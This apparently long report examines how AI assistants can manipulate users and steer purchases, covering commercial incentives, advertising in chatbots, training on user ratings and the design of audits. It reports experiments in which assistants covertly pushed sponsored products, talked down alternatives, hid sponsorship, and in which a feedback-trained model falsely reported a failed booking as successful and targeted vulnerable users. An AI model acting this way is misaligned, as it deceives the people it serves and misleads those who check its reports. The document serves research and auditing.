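Conversation adds to this in several ways. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an assistant can adjust its approach during an exchange and influence someone in small steps over a long period, and that people can review only a fraction of the conversations. A website can only infer from Helen's clicks why she hesitated, but an assistant can ask her and respond to her answer. It can also go from rearranging her options to arguing with her to playing on her guilt in one reply. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) argues that generative AI lets people experience technology as if it were human, which may make it awkward for Helen to keep refusing.

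Some of these features can also help Helen. She can ask an assistant which contracts it left out and why, although the answer is useful only if it is honest. El-Sayed and colleagues consider personalisation low-risk by itself, since good advice should fit the person who receives it. But they warn that it can make other tactics more effective, for instance when a system aims frightening messages at anxious people.

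### Whether software needs intentions to manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation, including Noggle's, require the manipulator to intend something. Some argue that software has no intentions, so only the people behind it can manipulate anyone. But a program may test thousands of variations of a message and keep whichever sells most. Without any person choosing it, the program could end up using a message that anybody would call manipulative if a salesperson had chosen it.

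Carroll and colleagues begin with incentives, which researchers can study without deciding whether software has a mind. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to their effects, and from those effects to its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through a person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. For example, if training rewards completed sales, one path runs from a deadline warning, through a customer's fear of missing out, to a sale. No path runs through the customer's feelings if training rewards only the accuracy of the listed prices.

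Such a path does not prove that the system will exploit it, because training may have been too short or the model too weak. Carroll and colleagues therefore still consider intent, but define it by behaviour. By their definition, a system intends something if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One sign would be that it adapts when the consequences change. Researchers could, for instance, make simulated customers stop responding to guilt and see whether the assistant switches tactics. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure intent. Even without an incentive, a model can learn to manipulate by imitating novels and other human writing.

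Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that someone can manipulate people through indifference, without intending to trick them. He describes a website owner whose software tests designs and automatically adopts the most effective one. If the winning design tricks customers, the owner has manipulated them by not caring how it worked. When no person chose the method, Klenk would ask whether its function is to show people reasons or merely to produce a result. He suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An evaluator could approximate this by giving the same model a system prompt with only the instruction to compare contracts fairly, then reading the two replies side by side. Klenk admits that his view might imply that all generative AI is manipulative, leaving no way to distinguish its legitimate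 uses.

The objection matters much more for deciding whom to blame than for protecting Helen, because misplaced guilt can distort her decision whether or not anyone meant it to. On blame, Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what they build. Tarsney even argues, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another.

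### What an evaluator can observe

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which results from what the person then believes or does. Helen could suffer either without the other. If the assistant frightened her into signing what happened to be the best contract available, she would suffer only process harm. She would suffer only outcome harm if the assistant gave her sound reasons for a two-year contract without knowing that she was moving abroad in the spring.

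Klenk and Hancock's *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy rather than make the usual assumption that manipulation always causes one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. The tactic may be objectionable, but it supports her own decision.

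Process harm is easier to look for before a product's release, because checking for it requires only the assistant's side of the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) estimates process harm by counting manipulative cues and outcome harm by measuring changes in what people believe and do. In that study, the number of cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so an evaluator needs both measures. Regulators may look mainly at outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

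El-Sayed and colleagues list cues that an evaluator can look for in a transcript. Most of the cues below come from their list of manipulative strategies. The list has no separate item for false urgency, but an invented deadline combines deception with the fear of missing out.

| Cue | In Helen's conversation | When similar words would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | "This price ends tonight", when it does not | The deadline is real |
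| Guilt | "Your children will suffer because you wanted to save £3." | Her choice would cut off a lodger who has paid for the connection |
| Fear | Repeated warnings about a rare fault | The contract would disconnect a medical alarm |
| Induced doubt | "You always get these things wrong, so leave it to me." | She has misread a fee, and the assistant shows her where |
| Social pressure | "Nobody sensible has a rolling contract any more." | Her neighbours report slow speeds with that provider |
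| Threat | "I'll stop helping you if you ignore my advice." | The assistant explains a real limit on what it can do |
| Unsupported promise | "You'll never have a slow evening again." | The contract guarantees a minimum speed |

The list also includes turning people against another group and blaming someone unfairly, which are more likely in political conversations than in broadband sales.

As the last column shows, an evaluator cannot identify manipulation from the wording alone. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder. Evaluators therefore have to check deadlines and prices and read the surrounding conversation. They also need written definitions, because everyday judgements of what is manipulative can differ sharply from philosophers' judgements.

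Some manipulation leaves no cue in the transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues classify cherry-picking, the selective sharing of information, as a change to the choice environment. A polite and accurate description of three contracts would pass every check in the table even if the assistant had left out a fourth that was cheaper and better. An evaluator can detect the omission only by comparing the assistant's reply with the contracts available at Helen's address.

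## Finding where an assistant's aims depart from its user's

If the assistant left the best contract off Helen's list, the cause might be a commission, training that rewarded short answers, or an out-of-date price list. Her conversation would look the same in each case. To find the cause, an evaluator has to examine decisions that other people made before she typed anything, and can do so by asking four questions:

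1. Who pays the operator, and what triggers the payment?
2. What did the developer train the model to maximise?
3. What do the operator's instructions tell the assistant to do?
4. What happens if the user leaves every setting alone?

An assistant's aims, in this sense, are the outcomes that these decisions favour.

### A commission the user cannot see

A deliberately simple illustration shows how a payment can change advice. Contract A is worth 10 to Helen, and its provider pays the operator nothing. Contract B is worth 8 to her and pays the operator 5. The assistant recommends the contract with the higher score:

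score = (1 − w) × value to Helen + w × commission

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the commission counts. Contract A scores 10(1 − w) and contract B scores 8(1 − w) + 5w. B wins when 5w is greater than 2(1 − w), which means w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. For example, A wins by 8 to 7.4 at a weight of 0.2, and B wins by 6.8 to 6 at 0.4.

An assistant could thus give Helen's interests more than twice the weight of the operator's and still recommend the worse contract. More generally, if B is worth d less to her and pays the operator a commission of c, the assistant recommends B once w exceeds d/(c + d). Raising the commission from 5 to 20 lowers this threshold to about 0.09. The threshold is also low when the two contracts are nearly equally good for Helen, but then she loses little by taking the worse one.

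Helen cannot observe w. She sees a recommendation for B, which an honest assistant might also give to someone who watched more television. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that, without access to the training data or fine-tuning, ChatGPT users cannot check whether a company has adjusted the answers to favour a product. Even the operator may not know w, because it summarises the combined effect of training, instructions and ranking, and need not appear anywhere in the software.

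Someone who can run the assistant with and without the payment can measure the payment's effect directly. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as how much the payment changes the probability that the assistant recommends a product to the same user in the same situation. In Helen's case, the change is zero below the threshold and one above it. Real assistants vary their answers, so the shift would probably be more gradual. An outsider could approximate the test by watching whether recommendations change when a provider changes its commission but not its contracts.

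Qiu and Mei's definition also covers influence that nobody has paid the operator for. An operator might favour its own products, or a seller might write a product description that exploits the model without the operator's knowledge. They suggest disclosure for paid influence, competition law for self-preference, and better security against outside sellers.

### Advertising and checkout in late 2026

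OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says that adults on the Free and Go plans see them and that the more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation and may also use past chats and reactions to earlier ads. It labels the ads, places them apart from the answer, and gives advertisers only aggregate figures on views and clicks.

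ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By the end of August, it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reports that the ads are available in 89 countries and have had more than 100,000 advertisers so far. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but its own figures, 63 in September plus 26 new ones, add up to 89.

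Qiu and Mei compared what companies' official pages said about the main assistants in May 2026. The table follows their comparison.

| Service | Commercial arrangement | Company's stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below replies on the Free and Go plans | Ads do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below replies, chosen using the whole conversation | Ads are separate from the reply |
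| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, within the overview | Google's existing auction systems rank the ads |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping; conversations may inform ads across Meta's apps | No paid placement in replies disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases inside the assistant | Advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | No ads | No advertiser influence or unsolicited product placement |

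Several companies have also let people buy things through an assistant, including OpenAI with Instant Checkout, Microsoft with Copilot Checkout and Perplexity with Instant Buy. Checkout can create an incentive much closer to the one in the broadband example. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not affect product results. Advertisers in ChatGPT, by contrast, pay for views or clicks, so OpenAI earns money whether or not anyone buys. An operator that sells subscriptions earns more by keeping its customers, which encourages it to give useful advice but also to do anything else that makes people reluctant to cancel.

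OpenAI's main safeguard is to keep advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and the system runs an ad auction. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the advertising models and code are separate from those that write the reply. If so, no advertiser's bid enters the answer, and w is zero there. Helen might read a fair recommendation for A with an ad for B underneath. The ad could still sway her, but she would know that somebody had paid for it.

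Separate software does not remove every commercial incentive, because the same company decides what the answers should be like. In *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers describe a system that chooses ads to show during conversations with an assistant. It reads both the user's messages and the assistant's reply, and is more likely to show ads when the reply has mentioned specific options. An operator could therefore create more room for ads by training its assistant to name more products, though the paper does not report that Microsoft did this. In a live test, the system increased revenue per thousand, a standard advertising measure, by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. The researchers trained it to choose ads that were relevant and different from one another, but an ad can be highly relevant without being a good deal, as an ad for contract B would be for Helen.

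### Training on approval

An assistant can depart from its user's interests even if nobody pays a commission. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and people usually approve or disapprove long before they know how the advice turned out. If Helen gave a thumbs-up to a cheerful recommendation for B and discovered the price rise a year later, a model trained on her rating would still learn from the thumbs-up.

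Approval also creates a deeper problem when the assistant can change what people approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this mathematically. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences. In their model, the person's state of mind at each step, written θ, can change, and the assistant's actions can help to change it. One common objective adds up the person's ratings over H steps, each made in the state of mind they have at the time:

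total reward = R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + … + R(θ_H)

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him a conspiracy theory at each of H steps scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), which is better than doing nothing when H is greater than two. The system then scores best by converting Bob, although he did not want it to at the start.

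The reasoning applies well beyond conspiracy theories. Suppose an assistant earns an average rating of r per conversation if it leaves someone's preferences alone. Changing them costs it a rating of −k in the first conversation and earns r′ in each later one. Over H conversations, changing them earns more when

(H − 1)r′ − k > Hr

If r′ is greater than r, this is true for any H above (r′ + k)/(r′ − r), so the initial loss only delays the point at which influence increases total reward. The calculation depends only on whether the new preferences produce higher ratings, not on whether they are good for the person. Carroll and colleagues prove a related theorem for cases with two possible sets of preferences and no way back to the first. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, every optimal strategy over a long enough period includes making it.

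Rewarding an assistant only for its next reply does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait earns an immediate click but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Optimising for what the person wanted at the start is not enough either, since people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious permits an action plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. Such caution can also prevent welcome influence on preferences, as when a tutor gets a student to enjoy algebra.

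Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to manipulate people for better ratings. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when they were told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it with good ratings.

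The model also learned which users to manipulate. The researchers made only some of the simulated users manipulable and hinted at this in their backgrounds, for example by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An evaluator who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

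That experiment used a small model from 2024 and simulated users who were probably easier to exploit than most people, so it does not show that current assistants target vulnerable users. But a milder form of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Researchers have since found that users gave higher ratings to real conversations with more potential to disempower them. An evaluator should therefore ask whether a developer trains on user ratings, and whether it also checks how the advice turned out.

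### Instructions and defaults

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a gentle instruction from the operator led most of 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. An evaluator should ask to see the current and earlier versions of the system prompt. If the operator refuses, the evaluator can sometimes put the same questions to the underlying model without the operator's instructions and compare the answers.

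An instruction can favour the operator without mentioning money. For example, if a separate program puts the operator's commercial partners first, "Show no more than three contracts" removes most of their competitors from the answer, even though it sounds like a way to keep answers short.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. ChatGPT's free users see ads unless they opt out, and those who opt out get fewer free messages each day. Google includes ads in AI Overviews for all users by default. To check the defaults in Helen's case, an evaluator could open a new account, change nothing, and record which contract the assistant selects, how many others it shows and whether it uses past conversations. The evaluator could then change the settings and repeat the request to see how much the defaults affect the results.

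The evaluator also needs to date the results, because operators revise their rules. OpenAI first said ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

### Who makes the decisions

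Findings from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, support investigating decisions as well as transcripts. In its preliminary report, published in July, the panel concludes that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", such as targeting and amplification, rather than individual outputs. It cites research in which further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive and prompting added another 27%. The panel was writing about information and democracy, so applying its conclusion to broadband advice is an extrapolation. It also says the evidence on how AI affects autonomy is still emerging.

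In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) agrees with the conclusion about design decisions but argues that the rest of the report undermines it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined objectives", but the UN panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio worries that governments will copy this definition and overlook the developers' responsibility.

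His criticism is fair when applied to the definition, but elsewhere the panel discusses the small number of firms that build the leading models and their "decisive role" in decisions about safety. In its conclusion about harm, the panel still doesn't say whose decisions it means, which matters when several companies are involved. In Helen's case, the broadband provider might offer the commission, one company might train the model, and another might write the instructions and set the defaults. Each could blame the others, so an evaluator should record who made each decision and who can reverse it.

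### When competition and reputation protect users

Companies have a good reply to much of this, since an assistant that gives bad advice will lose its users. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to put trust before revenue and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic offers an assistant without ads, so dissatisfied users can switch to it. Concern for reputation can even influence how a company trains its systems. Zuo and colleagues penalised their model twice as heavily for showing an unwelcome ad as for missing a chance to show one, because unwelcome ads can damage trust.

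Competition has affected the timing of ads too. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed advertising so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The company announced its plans for ads about six weeks later.

Concern for its reputation deters an operator from giving bad advice only if users can recognise that advice as bad. Suppose the operator earns 5 whenever it steers someone to contract B, users discover this with probability p, and each discovery costs it L in lost business. Steering is unprofitable only if p × L is greater than 5, so the loss per discovery must exceed 10 if half of users notice and 250 if one in fifty does.

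A diner can judge a recommended restaurant the same evening and try another assistant next time, but Helen buys broadband every two years and never sees how contract A would have worked out. If the assistant also holds years of her conversations, switching to a competitor may leave her worse off than the poor contract did. Switching also won't help if the competitor takes the same commissions.

For the same reason, a lack of complaints is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is encouraging evidence about clearly labelled ads, which users can see and judge, but it would be much weaker evidence about influence inside the answers. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which people often failed to notice ads that researchers had worked into a chatbot's replies. Reputation can restrain that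 kind of influence only if someone such as a regulator, journalist or consumer group tests many recommendations and publishes the results.

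## Testing whether an assistant steers purchases

An operator's contracts and instructions can show which products it wants to sell, but not whether its assistant gets customers to buy them. The best evidence on that comes from an online bookshop that researchers built to test it.

### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, report two experiments from January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people the retail price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.)

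Of the books each person saw, the software secretly marked a random fifth as sponsored. Because they were picked at random, the sponsored books were on average no better, cheaper or more popular than the rest. Without steering, people would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so any reliable excess is due to promotion.

Each person used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top and no label.
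- **Chat placement:** an assistant that showed sponsored books first but left the catalogue descriptions as they were.
- **Active persuasion:** the same assistant with a system prompt telling it to convince people to choose sponsored books and never to disclose this.
- **Labelled persuasion:** a persuading assistant, with a warning beforehand that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside them.
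- **Concealed persuasion:** a persuading assistant with an extra instruction to be subtle, so that people would not notice any bias.

Each chat ran on one of five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing |
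|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Instructing the assistant to persuade people greatly increased the share who chose a sponsored book, to 61.2%, while replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference. If 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, the assistant redirected about half of the other 80%.

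All five models could do this. Under active persuasion, the rate ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but only about 80 people used each model, and the differences between models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How the assistants persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues identified 11 tactics in the conversations and compared how often the assistants used each one for sponsored and unsponsored books. When actively persuading, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They were also 65 points more likely to tie a sponsored book to the reader's tastes, and 43 points more likely to make flattering claims about its reception that nobody could check against the catalogue. Provably false claims were rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

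The assistants also talked down the unsponsored books, adding caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often and giving them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. The researchers' examples of flat descriptions include "A collection of cosmic horror short stories". These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This association may not be causal, because the models adapted their tactics to each reader. Praise was also so common that the analysis could hardly detect its effect.

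A flat description, like an omitted contract, gives a reader of the transcript no sign of bias. Detecting the bias requires comparing how the assistant described the sponsored books with how it described the others.

### Whether people noticed

After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then pointed out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

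The score is the share of people who noticed any bias multiplied by the share of the books they pointed to that were sponsored. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% of people noticed bias, but 80.1% of the books they pointed to were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9%. Most people failed because they suspected nothing. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% noticed bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rates for search and chat placement, and 68.0% of the books they pointed to were sponsored.

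Some of these reports were probably guesses. In the search version, 11.7% of people reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected by chance.

The score for labelled persuasion, 35.1%, is harder to interpret. Most people did not report the bias despite being warned about it, but the question did not ask whether they had noticed the labels. Someone could see a label, think the recommendation was fair and answer that there was no bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have registered the labels without taking them into account when they judged the assistant's advice.

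### Redirection and loss

The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect people's choices, but not that this left them worse off, because a sponsored thriller was as likely to suit a reader as the unsponsored one beside it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also distinguishes the product someone selects from the benefit they get from it.

Salvi and colleagues looked for signs of loss by offering everyone $1 in place of their book. People who had been persuaded kept their books about as often as those who had not, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction. But the offer shows only whether someone valued the book at more than a dollar. It would not detect the loss to a reader who got a book worth $3 to them when they could have had one worth $7. Most people in every version of the experiment took the dollar, even though the average book in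 the catalogue cost $7.40, so few can have been very attached to their choice.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of people keeping their books fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion versions. This drop understates the reaction, since most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. About one in six of the people who had kept their book after active persuasion now gave it up (26 of roughly 152), compared with 10 of about 133 in the search version. In each group, 5 people switched from the dollar to the book.

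This debriefing is close to Christman's test of whether people still accept a preference once they learn how it arose. By that standard, most but not all of the readers who kept their books had made their own choice. But some people may have given up a book they would have enjoyed because they resented the trick. The share also fell by 3.2 points after chat placement, where the assistant had not tried to persuade anyone, and the sample is too small to show that the further 2-point drop with persuasion was more than chance. The drop is good evidence that some people object to hidden promotion, but it does little to show that persuasion led them to choose worse books.

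The results may not carry over to other purchases. Participants chose a cheap product in a single session, did not spend their own money, and had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. Helen would presumably be more careful with a two-year contract. But a real advertiser would match products to customers, which might make persuasion more effective.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) uses evidence from ordinary browsing to estimate what happens after an assistant recommends a brand to someone who has shown no recent interest in it. Google searches for the brand rise by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its website by 2.4. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. Their figures measure interest after an ordinary recommendation, so they are not comparable with the bookshop's, but they suggest that outside experiments, people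 also act on assistants' recommendations.

### Labels and warnings

Labels seem to offer little protection. In the bookshop, the label and the warning together reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The comparison is also weaker because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart. But even a 15-point reduction would have left about 46% of people choosing sponsored books, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

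One likely reason is that the label marked the sponsored book but did not change how the assistant behaved. Readers still saw an enthusiastic description of that book and lukewarm descriptions of the others. Some assistants even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Experiments on other kinds of influence have had similar results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Nearly everyone (97.8%) remembered the label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about flattery on 2,610 people. The warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the system and their desire to use it again, but had limited effect on whether its advice influenced them.

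A more specific warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion. The bookshop's warning disclosed something similar but had no clear benefit, perhaps because people are less guarded about novels than about politics, or because the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Anyone drafting a disclosure rule should therefore test the exact wording on the kind of purchase the rule would cover.

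### When the sponsored product is worse for the user

The bookshop's assistants were told to persuade, but in the sponsored-flight experiment the operator only encouraged the models to favour a sponsor over a much cheaper rival. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

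In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight. In a separate test, the customer was in serious financial trouble, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders if the user would benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested one, while the other models did so at least 60% of the time.

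Wu and colleagues also estimated what drives these recommendations, using the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

The log-odds rise as the recommendation becomes more likely. α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is its response to the extra cost to the user, and γ is its response to the operator's commission. Most models strongly favoured the sponsor and responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points.

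A model may favour a sponsor because its instructions mention one, whatever the sponsor pays. Watching whether recommendations change when a commission does, as suggested earlier, could therefore miss the steering. Comparing recommendations with and without the instruction is a better test.

An evaluator cannot rely on an instruction to put customers first. The instruction made many models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

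Users may be able to protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, customers asked for a neutral comparison table of every flight and then for the cheapest acceptable one, and sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models. The table may not account for most of the drop, because telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rate to 2.4% on its own. That instruction suits people who know that price matters most to them. It would not help much with choosing a novel, or if the assistant left the best option out of the table.

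Wu and colleagues used simulated customers, and the sponsored books in the bookshop experiment were no worse than the others. Together, the experiments show that models will recommend a sponsor's product even when it is worse and that people often follow a persuasive assistant, but neither shows real customers paying more as a result.

### Designing an audit

An auditor could fill that gap by combining the two designs. For assistants that recommend broadband contracts, the audit might work like this:

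1. Recruit people whose contracts are about to end, and record what they need before they use the assistant.
2. For each person, choose at random which contracts the assistant should favour. Include some that match a rival contract but cost more.
3. Randomly give people either this assistant or a neutral version with the same model, contracts and layout but no instruction to favour anything.
4. Record which contract each person chooses and how much more it costs than the cheapest one that meets their needs.
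5. Ask everyone which contracts they think the assistant favoured, even if they noticed no bias.
6. Reveal the truth and let everyone switch to another contract for free.

Salvi and colleagues had no neutral assistant, and used the 20% expected by chance as their baseline. That is enough to count redirected choices, but a neutral assistant would also show whether people would have found a better deal without the steering. An auditor could use it to measure how often people suspect steering when there is none, and how often they have second thoughts anyway, for comparison with regret after disclosure. Offering people another contract tests regret better than offering them a dollar, because it shows whether they would rather have had something else.

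The auditor must then decide how many people to recruit. Suppose 20% of people choose a favoured contract with the neutral assistant, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 30%. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.30 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The result is about 293 people per group. Smaller effects need far more people: detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,093 per group.

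The bookshop result on labels is uncertain because the groups were too small. By the same formula, reliably detecting a fall from 61.2% to 55.5% would take about 1,170 people per group. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 per group, a number they had chosen to detect differences of roughly 10 points.

The auditor should save everything the assistant displays, not just its top recommendation. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that an assistant can rank the best product first and still cause a harmful switch by displaying a particular alternative beside it. The order of the assistant's questions matters too, because asking Helen about sport before her budget may make a television package seem more relevant. General quality tests are unlikely to reveal these effects. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to include advertising lowered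 their scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%.

If another AI model classifies the replies, the auditor should have people check a sample. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three AI judges read the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early run, one judge had too little room to finish its reasoning and returned blank answers, which reduced the measured rate to 4.7%. Judges matter less when real customers take part, because the auditor can simply count what they bought. (An AI agent that buys without asking leaves no customer's choice to count, so it needs different checks.)

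Only the operator can randomise instructions in a live product, so an outside auditor needs the operator's cooperation or the legal power to require it. Without either, the auditor can build a copy from the same model and a plausible system prompt, as both research teams did. Testing the copy shows what such an assistant could do to customers, but not what a particular company's assistant is doing.

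## Testing whether an assistant changes beliefs and personal decisions

Researchers who study politics, health or careers can rarely count people's choices directly, as they could in a shopping experiment. They usually ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation with an assistant, or ask weeks later what they did about the advice. The measured effects range from almost none to very large, and much of the difference comes from the topic and how soon after the conversation people answered.

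### One model tested on policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, ran the broadest of these tests, on Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies covered three subjects in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in all. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers randomly gave each person one of the following:

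- **Told to manipulate:** an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting one option and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear.
- **Goal only:** an assistant with the same hidden goal, no instruction to manipulate, and an instruction not to deceive.
- **Cards:** no assistant, just a set of cards with arguments that favoured one option.

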